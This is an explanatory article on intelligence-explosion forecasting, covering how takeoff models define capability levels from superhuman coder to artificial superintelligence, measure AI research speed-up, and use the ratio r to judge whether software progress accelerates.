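# From human-level AI to superintelligence: how intelligence-explosion models time the steps

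## What is an intelligence explosion, and what do models of it try to date?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Each improvement makes the systems better at research, so the next improvement comes sooner. If this continues for long enough, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters have built models that divide this rise into steps, such as the step from AI that writes all of a company's code to AI that does all of its research, and estimate how long each step would take. Their estimates range from months to decades.

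The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

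As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, Good's argument depends on a repetition he left implicit, in which a first system designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on. The argument also doesn't establish how long each round takes. If each round took twice as long as the one before, better machines would keep arriving, but at longer and longer intervals. An explosion requires the rounds to get shorter, which depends on whether AI's research ability grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

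Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, brought time into the argument. He expected that once greater-than-human intelligence drove progress, it would create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He based this on an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such mental trials even faster would gain a similar advantage over humans. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He said he had only analogies to go on for what would happen in the month or two, or the day or two, after it arrived. This kind of analogy is a reason to expect faster progress, but it provides no estimate of how much faster.

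### Timelines and takeoff

Vinge answered two questions at once, and people still treat them as one. The first is when AI will reach roughly human level, which forecasters call the question of timelines. The second is how long AI will then take to get far beyond human level, a period known as takeoff.

A recent forecast of the first kind comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. That date does not settle how long the next stage would last. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) addressed that question in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assumed that AI matching the best human coders, but running much faster and in many copies, would arrive in March 2027, and estimated how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.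 Their median estimate was about a year. A reader can accept or reject that estimate regardless of whether they find March 2027 plausible.

The two answers can even move in opposite directions. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare two economic models of AI progress, one by the researcher Tom Davidson and a later one called GATE, by the research institute Epoch AI. GATE builds on Davidson's model, but investment drives its software research, whereas in Davidson's model better software feeds directly into further research. GATE gives slightly earlier dates than Davidson's model but a less aggressive takeoff.

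The usual names for takeoff speeds come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length of a takeoff limits how people can respond. Governments could pass and revise laws over decades, but if a takeoff lasted minutes, people would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared. The one-year takeoff of Kokotajlo and Lifland is moderate on Bostrom's scale, though they call such progress fast.

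Bostrom also wrote the speed as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The higher the recalcitrance, the less intelligence a given amount of effort adds. Past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so optimisation power grows as the system improves. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but did not rule out a slow one. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot settle anything by itself, but it moves the dispute to two quantities that people can try to estimate, as the later models do.

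### What goes into AI progress

A company trains an AI model by running a learning algorithm over a large amount of data on many specialised chips. Training compute is the computing power, or "compute", that the company uses to produce the model, and experiment compute is what it uses to try out ideas beforehand. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month in which most of a project's compute goes into one big training run and several teams share the rest. The teams test ideas at very small scale first, and only the promising ones move up to larger trials and eventually into the big run.

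The other main input is research labour: thinking up experiments, writing the code for them and making sense of the results. Labour and experiment compute together produce better algorithms and better training data, and each is of limited use without the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, observes that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, while compute without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

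software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With these exponents, ten times the labour on the same compute gives about 3.5 times the software progress, and ten times both gives ten times the progress. The exponents are a modelling assumption, and different values would change how much extra labour increases progress when compute is fixed.

Modellers use effective compute to put hardware and software on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines converted expected progress in algorithms into the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper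 to develop each year. At that rate, a company that uses the same training compute a year later has about three times the effective compute, or about nine times if it also triples its training compute.

Modellers usually estimate efficiency by asking how much less compute today's algorithms need to match an old model. They could just as well ask how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new model. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this second number may be far larger, and that for some abilities no amount of compute would have been enough, though they concede that it is harder to measure. If they are right, the usual estimates understate what software research achieves.

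Most takeoff models concentrate on software because its feedback loop is faster. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train a better AI, whereas a better chip design has to be manufactured, and producing the chips at scale takes a long time. Once AI does the research, better software also increases the number of researchers. In the simplest models, the amount of AI labour is the compute that runs it multiplied by its efficiency, so an algorithm that halves the compute each AI researcher needs doubles the number of researchers on the same chips. Accelerating progress of this kind, on a fixed stock of chips, is called a software intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a model that tracks only efficiency describes an explosion in the quantity of research labour, not in intelligence, and so gives something like a lower bound. Sceptics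 expect the loop to stall because the same chips also have to run the experiments.

### Three measures of speed-up

The question of how much AI speeds up AI research has at least three answers, depending on what you compare. The example of a hypothetical company shows how much the answers can differ.

| Measure | What it compares | Value at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift | Productivity of the research staff, with AI help and without it | 9 |
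| Progress multiplier | Speed of software improvement, with AI help and without it | 3 |
| Pace of progress | Speed at which overall capabilities rise, now and in an earlier period | 2 |

Before AI helped with research, the company's effective compute grew ninefold a year, with a threefold gain from extra training compute and another threefold gain from better software. AI now lets each researcher do nine days' work in a day, but it doesn't change the compute available for experiments. Suppose for simplicity that labour and experiment compute matter equally. The speed of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so it triples, and the company makes three years of software gains in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Training compute still triples, so effective compute grows 81-fold in the year, which is two years' growth at the old rate.

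Takeoff models need the progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as the number of weeks of work without AI help that would match one week with it, if the company may not add significant compute in either case. If the multiplier holds steady, software research that would take humans alone nine years would take the invented company three. Using the labour uplift by mistake would give an answer of one year.

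In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that a labour uplift of ten means each researcher gets ten working days for every day that passes outside. This is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done. Her post reverses the invented company's calculation, working back from the pace of progress to the labour uplift. It starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic had recently been progressing about twice as fast as before. If AI caused the doubling, Cotra reasons, software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and the labour uplift may be around ten. She calls that last figure very uncertain, and readers cannot check METR's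 estimate for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Direct measurements of uplift are narrower. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups had AI help, so the figure measures the newer model's gain over the older one on this task, not the labour uplift over working without AI.

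Pace of progress compares the present with the past, so a company that bought chips faster than before would show a higher pace even if AI contributed nothing to its research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) use the phrase differently in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, where their figure of roughly 65% compares real events with their own earlier scenario.

### Median, mode and 80% interval

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. That year was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, but many readers took it for their central estimate. Their medians, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the co-authors, gives 2028 as the lead author's median for the intelligence explosion. Others on the team had medians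 later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The lead author's median had been 2027 when the project began, and Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a great deal of work.

The mode and median differ because these forecasts are skewed. A step cannot take less than zero time, but it can take decades, so the range of possible dates extends much further on the late side. Forecasters show the spread with an 80% interval, which means they give the true value a 10% chance of falling below it and a 10% chance of falling above it. These intervals are based more on judgement than on measurement, and Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuition.

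*Takeoff Forecast* gives a median of 0.3 years, or a little under four months, for the step from AI that equals the best human researchers to AI vastly better than them. The 80% interval runs from 0.04 years, about two weeks, to 56 years. The 10% chance of more than 56 years is enough to put the average above five and a half years, far above the median.

Adding the medians of separate steps does not give the median for the whole sequence. The three steps in *Takeoff Forecast* have medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, which add up to about nine months. The median for the whole sequence is thirteen months, from March 2027 to April 2028, because a long delay at any one step holds up the rest. The 80% interval for the end date runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

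## What levels lie beyond human level, and how are they defined?

"Human level" is too vague to mark the start or end of a step when timing it. An AI might match a typical office worker, the best programmer at an AI company, or the top expert in every field, and these milestones could be years apart. Forecasters therefore use narrower levels, most of which concern only AI research, because skill at AI research speeds progress to the next level.

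### From coding to superintelligence

The lowest level in Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast is the superhuman coder (SC). A company has an SC when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent on average finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The agents need not think or type 30 times as fast, only finish tasks that quickly. Coding here means building and running experiments, not deciding which ones to run.

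A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same conditions for all of AI research, so it also needs what forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that the fictional company in *AI 2027* could run 200,000 copies of an SAR on 5% of its compute. They treated these as equivalent to 50,000 agents working 30 times as fast as the best humans, or about 30 agents for each human researcher.

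These definitions combine skill with speed, numbers and cost. An AI as skilled as the best researcher, but too expensive to run in such numbers, would not be an SAR. It could become one without gaining skill if someone found a cheaper way to run it.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model drops both factors of 30. Its first level is the automated coder (AC). An AI qualifies as an AC if a present-day company could replace all its human coders with the AI, running on 5% of the company's compute, and work as fast as it would with the coders and no AI. The new SAR must also qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the compute, match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the company's top researcher.

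The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the AC by an employer's choice. A company that has one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland and colleagues have a similar test for the SAR. A company that has one would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. The human side of this comparison is stronger than in the earlier version, which used the best researcher at a single company.

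An AI can pass the AC test and still be worse than humans at some tasks, if its speed and numbers make up for it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the test is ambiguous and that no company actually faces the choice. A company can keep both its engineers and its AI, so watching what companies do can't settle whether AC has arrived.

The last two levels extend beyond research. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts at almost every cognitive task. The project has largely dropped the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), but where the term still appears in its charts, it means TED-AI. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by as much as a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) surpasses the best human researcher at research.

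| Level | What the AI can do | Resources it may use |
|---|---|---|
| SC | Coding for AI research, 30 times as fast as the best coder and in 30 times as many copies as there are researchers | 5% of the company's compute |
| AC | All the work of the company's coding staff | 5% of the company's compute |
| SAR (April 2025) | All AI research, at the best researcher's level, with the SC's speed and numbers | 5% of the company's compute |
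| SAR (December 2025) | All AI research, with the taste of a staff made up of top researchers | 1% of the company's compute for research taste, 5% for coding |
| SIAR | AI research, above the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | Same as the SAR |
| TED-AI | 95% of US remote-work jobs, though not all at once | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare; half of US AI compute for any tenth of the jobs |
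| ASI | The same share of jobs, above the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median professional | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |

### Measuring beyond the best human

Above the best human there is nobody left to compare an AI with. Kokotajlo and Lifland deal with this by taking the gap between the median researcher at a leading company and the best one, and adding two more gaps of the same size above the best. They measure the gaps in logarithms, which means that equal gaps are equal ratios:

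log(SIAR) − log(best) = 2 × [log(best) − log(median)]

SIAR ÷ best = (best ÷ median)²

A small survey of AI researchers suggested that the best researcher's taste is worth 3.25 times the median's. A SIAR's taste is then worth about 10.6 (3.25²) times the best researcher's and about 34 times the median's, so it could make the same progress as the best researcher with roughly a tenth of the experimental resources.

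Measuring the gap between researchers in logarithms sets a much higher bar for a SIAR than measuring it in plain units would. The best researcher is worth 3.25 median researchers, a difference of 2.25. Adding twice that difference to the best researcher's value would put a SIAR at 7.75 median researchers, or only 2.4 of the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred logarithms because they think researchers' abilities follow a lognormal distribution, in which each step up the ranking multiplies a person's value instead of adding a fixed amount to it.

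Squaring also magnifies any error in the first ratio. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had raised his estimate of the ratio from 3.7 to 4, based on a forthcoming evaluation of research taste. That change raises a SIAR from the equivalent of about 14 of the best researchers to 16. The 2025 survey's figure for engineering and taste together was 6.25, which would give 39, so people who agree on the definition of a SIAR can still have quite different machines in mind.

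The December 2025 model expresses the same idea in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out a population is. In a normal distribution, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the middle. If the company has 1,000 researchers, the best of them would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and a SIAR about 9.3. Only one researcher in roughly 10²⁰ would be as good as the SIAR, and that is almost a billion times the number of people who have ever lived, so the AI Futures Project asks its readers to imagine drawing researchers from an unlimited number of parallel Earths. If ability is lognormal, this version gives the same answer as the one with ratios.

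To define ASI, the project had to decide who counts as the median professional. The best member of a large profession is usually further from the median than the best member of a small one, and some professions are more selective than others. The project therefore uses the median of an imaginary profession in which everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, has been professionally trained for the task.

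### Other ladders

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defined AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He gave a separate argument for each step.

For the first level, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by a mindless process, so people should be able to produce it too, and that a machine could in principle emulate a brain. The step to AI+ requires what he called an extendible method, one that people can improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, but ordinary human reproduction is not. The step to AI++ relies on the same repetition as Good's argument, starting from an AI+. It also assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality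 thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system could design one that was 10% more capable, 25 rounds would give a roughly tenfold gain. If the gains shrank quickly enough, the series could level off well short of AI++.

Chalmers expected each of the two later steps within decades, unless, for example, a disaster or a deliberate decision prevented it. He also called AI++ superintelligence, but his estimates aren't comparable with those for ASI. The distance from a mouse to the most intelligent human is surely much more than twice the distance from a median professional to the best professional, so a system could pass the ASI threshold and still be far below AI++.

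Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies superintelligence by kind rather than level. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. In these terms, the two factors of 30 in the SC are speed and collective advantages, while the two extra gaps in the SIAR are a difference of quality. Bostrom thought that any one of the three kinds could eventually build the others, so it would matter less which came first.

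Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues (2023), covers the human range in more detail. It grades AI by performance and generality. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), "Competent" AI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" AI at the 90th and "Virtuoso" AI at the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the scheme treats AI as either narrow or general. They proposed five grades of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

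*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, goes further in that direction. It proposes scoring an AI on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing each score with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. This gives a profile of strengths and weaknesses rather than a single level. However, neither scheme is much use for timing a takeoff. The original has only one level above all humans, so a system that barely beat the best expert in everything and an ASI would both be "Superhuman". The most demanding profile in the follow-up is still a comparison with people.

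Effective compute is a scale that extends beyond the best human. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, as Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise it, predicts that if software progress takes off by itself, it will increase effective compute by two or three orders of magnitude (a hundredfold to a thousandfold). Davidson also counts in years of progress at the usual rate, and treats three years as roughly three to four orders of magnitude. Both units make it easy to add up progress, but neither indicates what an AI can do as a result. Both also require a separate measure of ability, because someone has to decide when two models are equally capable before they can say that new algorithms are worth ten times the compute. The AI Futures Project gave this as one reason for displaying the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, instead of effective compute.

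Ryan Greenblatt, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, defines levels by labour uplift. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having all its employees work three times as fast. His scale leaves out the supply of experiment compute as far as possible, because that depends on the company, not the AI. The scale starts well below human level, where people can already try to measure uplift. Greenblatt thinks it becomes less helpful once AI makes human labour obsolete. He marks that point with an earlier version of TED-AI, which must also work at least twice as fast as human experts and cost no more than five times as much. He describes everything above that level only as "very generally superhuman", and says it is hard to be more precise.

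### Is the human range a sound ruler?

Kokotajlo and Lifland think it is reasonable to extend the human scale upwards because they see no sign of research ability levelling off among the best people. They argue that it would be a coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the level of the best human measured. That is a fair reason to expect something above the best researcher, but it doesn't show that ability continues on the same curve for another two gaps. If the curve flattened soon after the human range, a SIAR might not be possible.

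They also suggest that the best researcher from a thousand Earths, or a million, might have ten times the taste of today's best, which would roughly match a SIAR. Their lognormal curve gives a lower figure. With the 3.25 ratio, the best of a billion researchers (a thousand on each of a million Earths) would have about three times the taste of our best. A factor of ten would require a distribution with a longer upper tail than the one they assume. They call the suggestion highly speculative, and a threefold difference in where a level is set could greatly change how long it takes to reach.

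The definition of a SIAR also depends on the staff of one company. Under the same curve, the best researcher at a company with 100 researchers would be worth about 2.4 median researchers instead of 3.25, and a SIAR there would be worth 14 instead of 34. The AI Futures Project standardised the population for ASI but not for the SIAR. Burnell and colleagues avoid relying on the highest score in their human sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The SAR, SIAR and ASI all rely on such a maximum.

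More fundamentally, it may not always be meaningful to measure an AI by how many top researchers it is worth. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that AI would eventually make discoveries that human civilisation could never have made, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. No number of researchers would be equivalent to such an AI. The measure works best for an AI that does the same kind of research as people, only better.

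### Levels that coincide or come apart

Some of the order is true by definition. Coding is part of AI research, so an SC cannot arrive after a full SAR, and in the later model every SAR and SIAR must also be an AC. The levels can still arrive together. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR or very close to one. They cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. If coding were the last research skill that AI mastered, the step from SC to SAR would take no time.

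Some evidence supports that order. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which found that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The AI Futures Project still expected the AC to come later. But research taste on tasks with checkable answers may be the easiest kind for AI to learn.

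Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why ease of checking matters so much in software engineering. Companies can more easily train an AI on work that can be scored automatically, and the AI can repeatedly check and correct its own work. An AI may therefore complete an enormous program with a clear test of success but do much worse on a smaller job without one. An AC has to do both kinds of work, or at least be fast enough at one to make up for the other.

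*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, splits research taste into two skills. One is finding improvements in small experiments that still work at full scale, which a company can measure. The other is finding improvements that have real value and don't just raise a test score, which is much harder to measure. When both skills improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model predicts TED-AI in June 2027. When the harder skill improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, but the comparison shows that a single score for research taste can hide differences with a large effect on timing. For the company of 1,000 researchers, the 6.2 standard deviations between the best researcher and a SIAR would take about two years of progress at the 2025 pace if taste improved at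 the faster rate, and about twelve at the slower one. With AI help, either could take less calendar time.

Lambert, an AI researcher, expects longer gaps between the levels. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he agrees that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models dramatically different in nature. On that view, an AC could arrive soon and an ASI much later, if ever.

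Uneven ability affects TED-AI more than any other level, since a few persistent weaknesses are enough to delay it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the problem, in which larger models become more reliable on average but still fail badly on some tasks. A commenter on Greenblatt's post gave the example of engineers deep in the chip supply chain who have detailed knowledge of their own operation. An AI that already beat humans at everything important might still need a month with these engineers before it could take over their work. By the time it qualified as a TED-AI, it could be vastly superhuman in most fields. Greenblatt replied that he now leaves narrow, job-specific experience out of the comparison, which means an AI with the same abilities would qualify sooner.

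The order of the SAR and TED-AI is also uncertain. Greenblatt thinks the SAR is probably the lower level, because a TED-AI can't have serious weaknesses, even in areas such as vision that an AI researcher may not need. But a TED-AI could also need more than 1% of a company's compute to do the company's research, in which case it would reach expert level across the economy before it counted as an SAR. The definitions also don't determine whether a TED-AI or a SIAR comes first.

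### How a new definition changes an interval

Replacing the SC with the AC as the start of takeoff made takeoff longer, even for forecasters whose views had not changed. An AC has to match a company's existing coders, while an SC has to match 30 times as many coders, all as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. Lifland describes the SC as "somewhat stronger", so it would normally arrive later.

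A single forecast can give different durations depending on which milestones mark the start and end of a step. Suppose a forecaster expects an AC in January 2028, an SC in July 2028 and ASI in January 2030. Takeoff lasts 18 months if measured from the SC and 24 if measured from the AC. If the forecaster also expects the original SAR in January 2029 and the new, less demanding one in October 2028, the step from SC to the original SAR takes six months, and the step from AC to the new SAR takes nine.

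The AI Futures Project measured takeoff from the SC in both its new model and its 2025 forecast when it compared the two. Takeoff was still slower in the new model, so the change of starting level cannot explain that difference.

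## When does each step come faster than the one before?

A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* begins with the general conditions under which such a loop speeds up growth. For AI progress to accelerate, research labour has to grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

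### The condition for acceleration

Most takeoff models rely on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. For AI software it reads:

growth rate of software = k × (research effort)^λ ÷ (software level)^β

The software level measures how good the algorithms are, for example their efficiency relative to a starting date, and k is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to labour. It equals 1 if twice the effort makes progress twice as fast, and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data as two gains the field could make only once.

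With β above zero, a research staff of constant size makes slower and slower progress. Companies have kept up the pace by hiring. The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, and in the equation it equals λ ÷ β. If both double every year, r is 1.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and that λ = 1. If r = 2, doubling the total research effort so far doubles software efficiency twice, which makes the workforce four times as large. The next doubling of total effort requires twice as much work as the last, but with four times the workforce it takes half the time. If r = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the time stays the same. If r is below 1, the workforce grows by less than the work, so each doubling takes longer than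 the one before, even though AI does all the research.

The same reasoning gives the length of each doubling of software, when the return to labour is 1:

length of a doubling ÷ length of the doubling before = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the lengths in months are:

| r | First doubling | Fifth | Tenth | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 20 |
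| 1.2 | 6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 38 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 12 | 28.5 | 148 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Under the formula, taken literally, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 20.5 months if r = 2, or 55 months if r = 1.2, so software would become infinitely efficient by the end of that time.

No real process could do that. With r = 2, the twentieth doubling would take six hours and the thirtieth eleven minutes, by which time software would be a billion times as efficient as at the start. Training and testing a new model takes longer than eleven minutes, experiments need chips, and any task presumably requires some minimum amount of computation. The formula also assumes that r never changes, although researchers find the easiest ideas first. It is best read as describing how doubling times change while r stays constant.

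A low return to labour (λ) can lengthen the whole schedule without changing whether progress accelerates, so two forecasters who agree on r can still disagree by years about timing. With λ included, the exponent in the formula becomes λ × (1/r − 1). A study of the chess program Stockfish found a λ of about 0.4. At that value, the 55 months for r = 1.2 become 133 months, or about eleven years.

If r is above 1, each doubling of software is faster than the last, but each step between levels is faster than the one before only if later steps don't require too many more doublings. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first step takes three doublings, or about 16 months. If the next step also takes three doublings, it lasts about 11 months. If it takes six, it lasts more than 19 months, longer than the first step.

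### Models that use the equation

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) covers both the approach to full automation and what follows. In its framework, AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute and work on better algorithms. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

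Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the point where AI has fully automated AI research. They repeatedly drew random values for r and the other uncertain quantities and recorded how much progress followed. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

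These results depend on the initial speed of research as well as on r. Davidson converts three years of progress into at least a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings. With r = 1.2, ten doublings fit into a year only if the first takes about two months. If software efficiency triples every year, it doubles about every seven and a half months, so the handover to AI would have to make research roughly four times as fast before any further acceleration. A smaller initial speedup would mean a longer takeoff for the same r.

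In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), AI takes over tasks across the economy, output grows, and part of the extra output pays for chips and for research on hardware and software. Spending replaces research effort in the equation. The model's return to spending on software research is only 0.14, which is the 0.4 found for Stockfish multiplied by 0.35 because doubling a research budget does not double the labour it buys. Doubling the budget therefore speeds up software progress by only about 10%, while each doubling of software efficiency slows it by about 20%.

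Dividing those exponents (0.14 ÷ 0.32) gives 0.44 doublings of software for each doubling of spending. With the undiscounted 0.4, the ratio would be 1.25. The discount alone moves the loop from above the threshold to below it, which helps explain why GATE produces a gentler takeoff than Davidson's model. The discount makes sense for hiring people, whose salaries rise when companies compete for them, but it is harder to defend for AI researchers, which a company can copy onto whatever chips it has.

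Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put these loops into one framework. They draw AI development as a diagram of arrows and give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it. Progress accelerates without added inputs if the strengths of the loops from algorithmic efficiency to its own rate of improvement add up to more than 1. When AI does all the research, higher efficiency makes new ideas harder to find, which gives an elasticity of 1 − β, and adds research labour, which contributes λ. The sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is the same condition as r > 1.

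In this framework, full automation need not lead to the explosion that Good expected. Even if AI can do everything that human researchers did, ideas can get harder to find faster than the number of AIs grows, as in the last row of the table above. In that case, automation might still bring a large one-off increase in speed, with each later doubling taking longer. Cunningham and colleagues also include loops in which more capable AI earns money that pays for chips and data. These loops are slower, but they can push the total above 1 when the software loop is too weak by itself.

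They then asked whether the software loop is strong enough now. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one extra point takes about 15% more effective compute. They estimated the return to research at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. A 15% gain in efficiency therefore takes about 15% more research effort, so each new point has to make research at least 15% more productive for the next point to come as quickly.

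The actual figure seems to have been lower. Between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would leave the loop even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the latest points to raise productivity more than the early ones. A slightly higher score may speed up research much more once AI can run whole projects than when it can barely help. So the calculation doesn't rule out that newer models have crossed the threshold or soon will.

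An acceleration can also stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each make up half the cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and the other process now makes up nearly all of it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. In such cases, a fast step to one level would be a poor guide to how long the next will take.

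### Estimates of r

Davidson once put r at about 2, and he and Houlden later used 1.2. The step lengths in *AI 2027* imply an r of about 4. Tadepalli compared his own estimate with several others, including those by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for language models and computer vision and by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess. The last column shows what each central value would imply if the first doubling took six months and the return to labour were 1.

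| Estimate | r | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by *AI 2027* | about 4 | none given | 15 months |
| Davidson, earlier figure | 2 | none given | 20 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 21 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 34 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 38 months |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 49 months |
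| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 10 years |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Raising the value from 2 to 4 shortens the ten doublings by only five months, whereas lowering it from 1.2 to 0.83 adds seven years.

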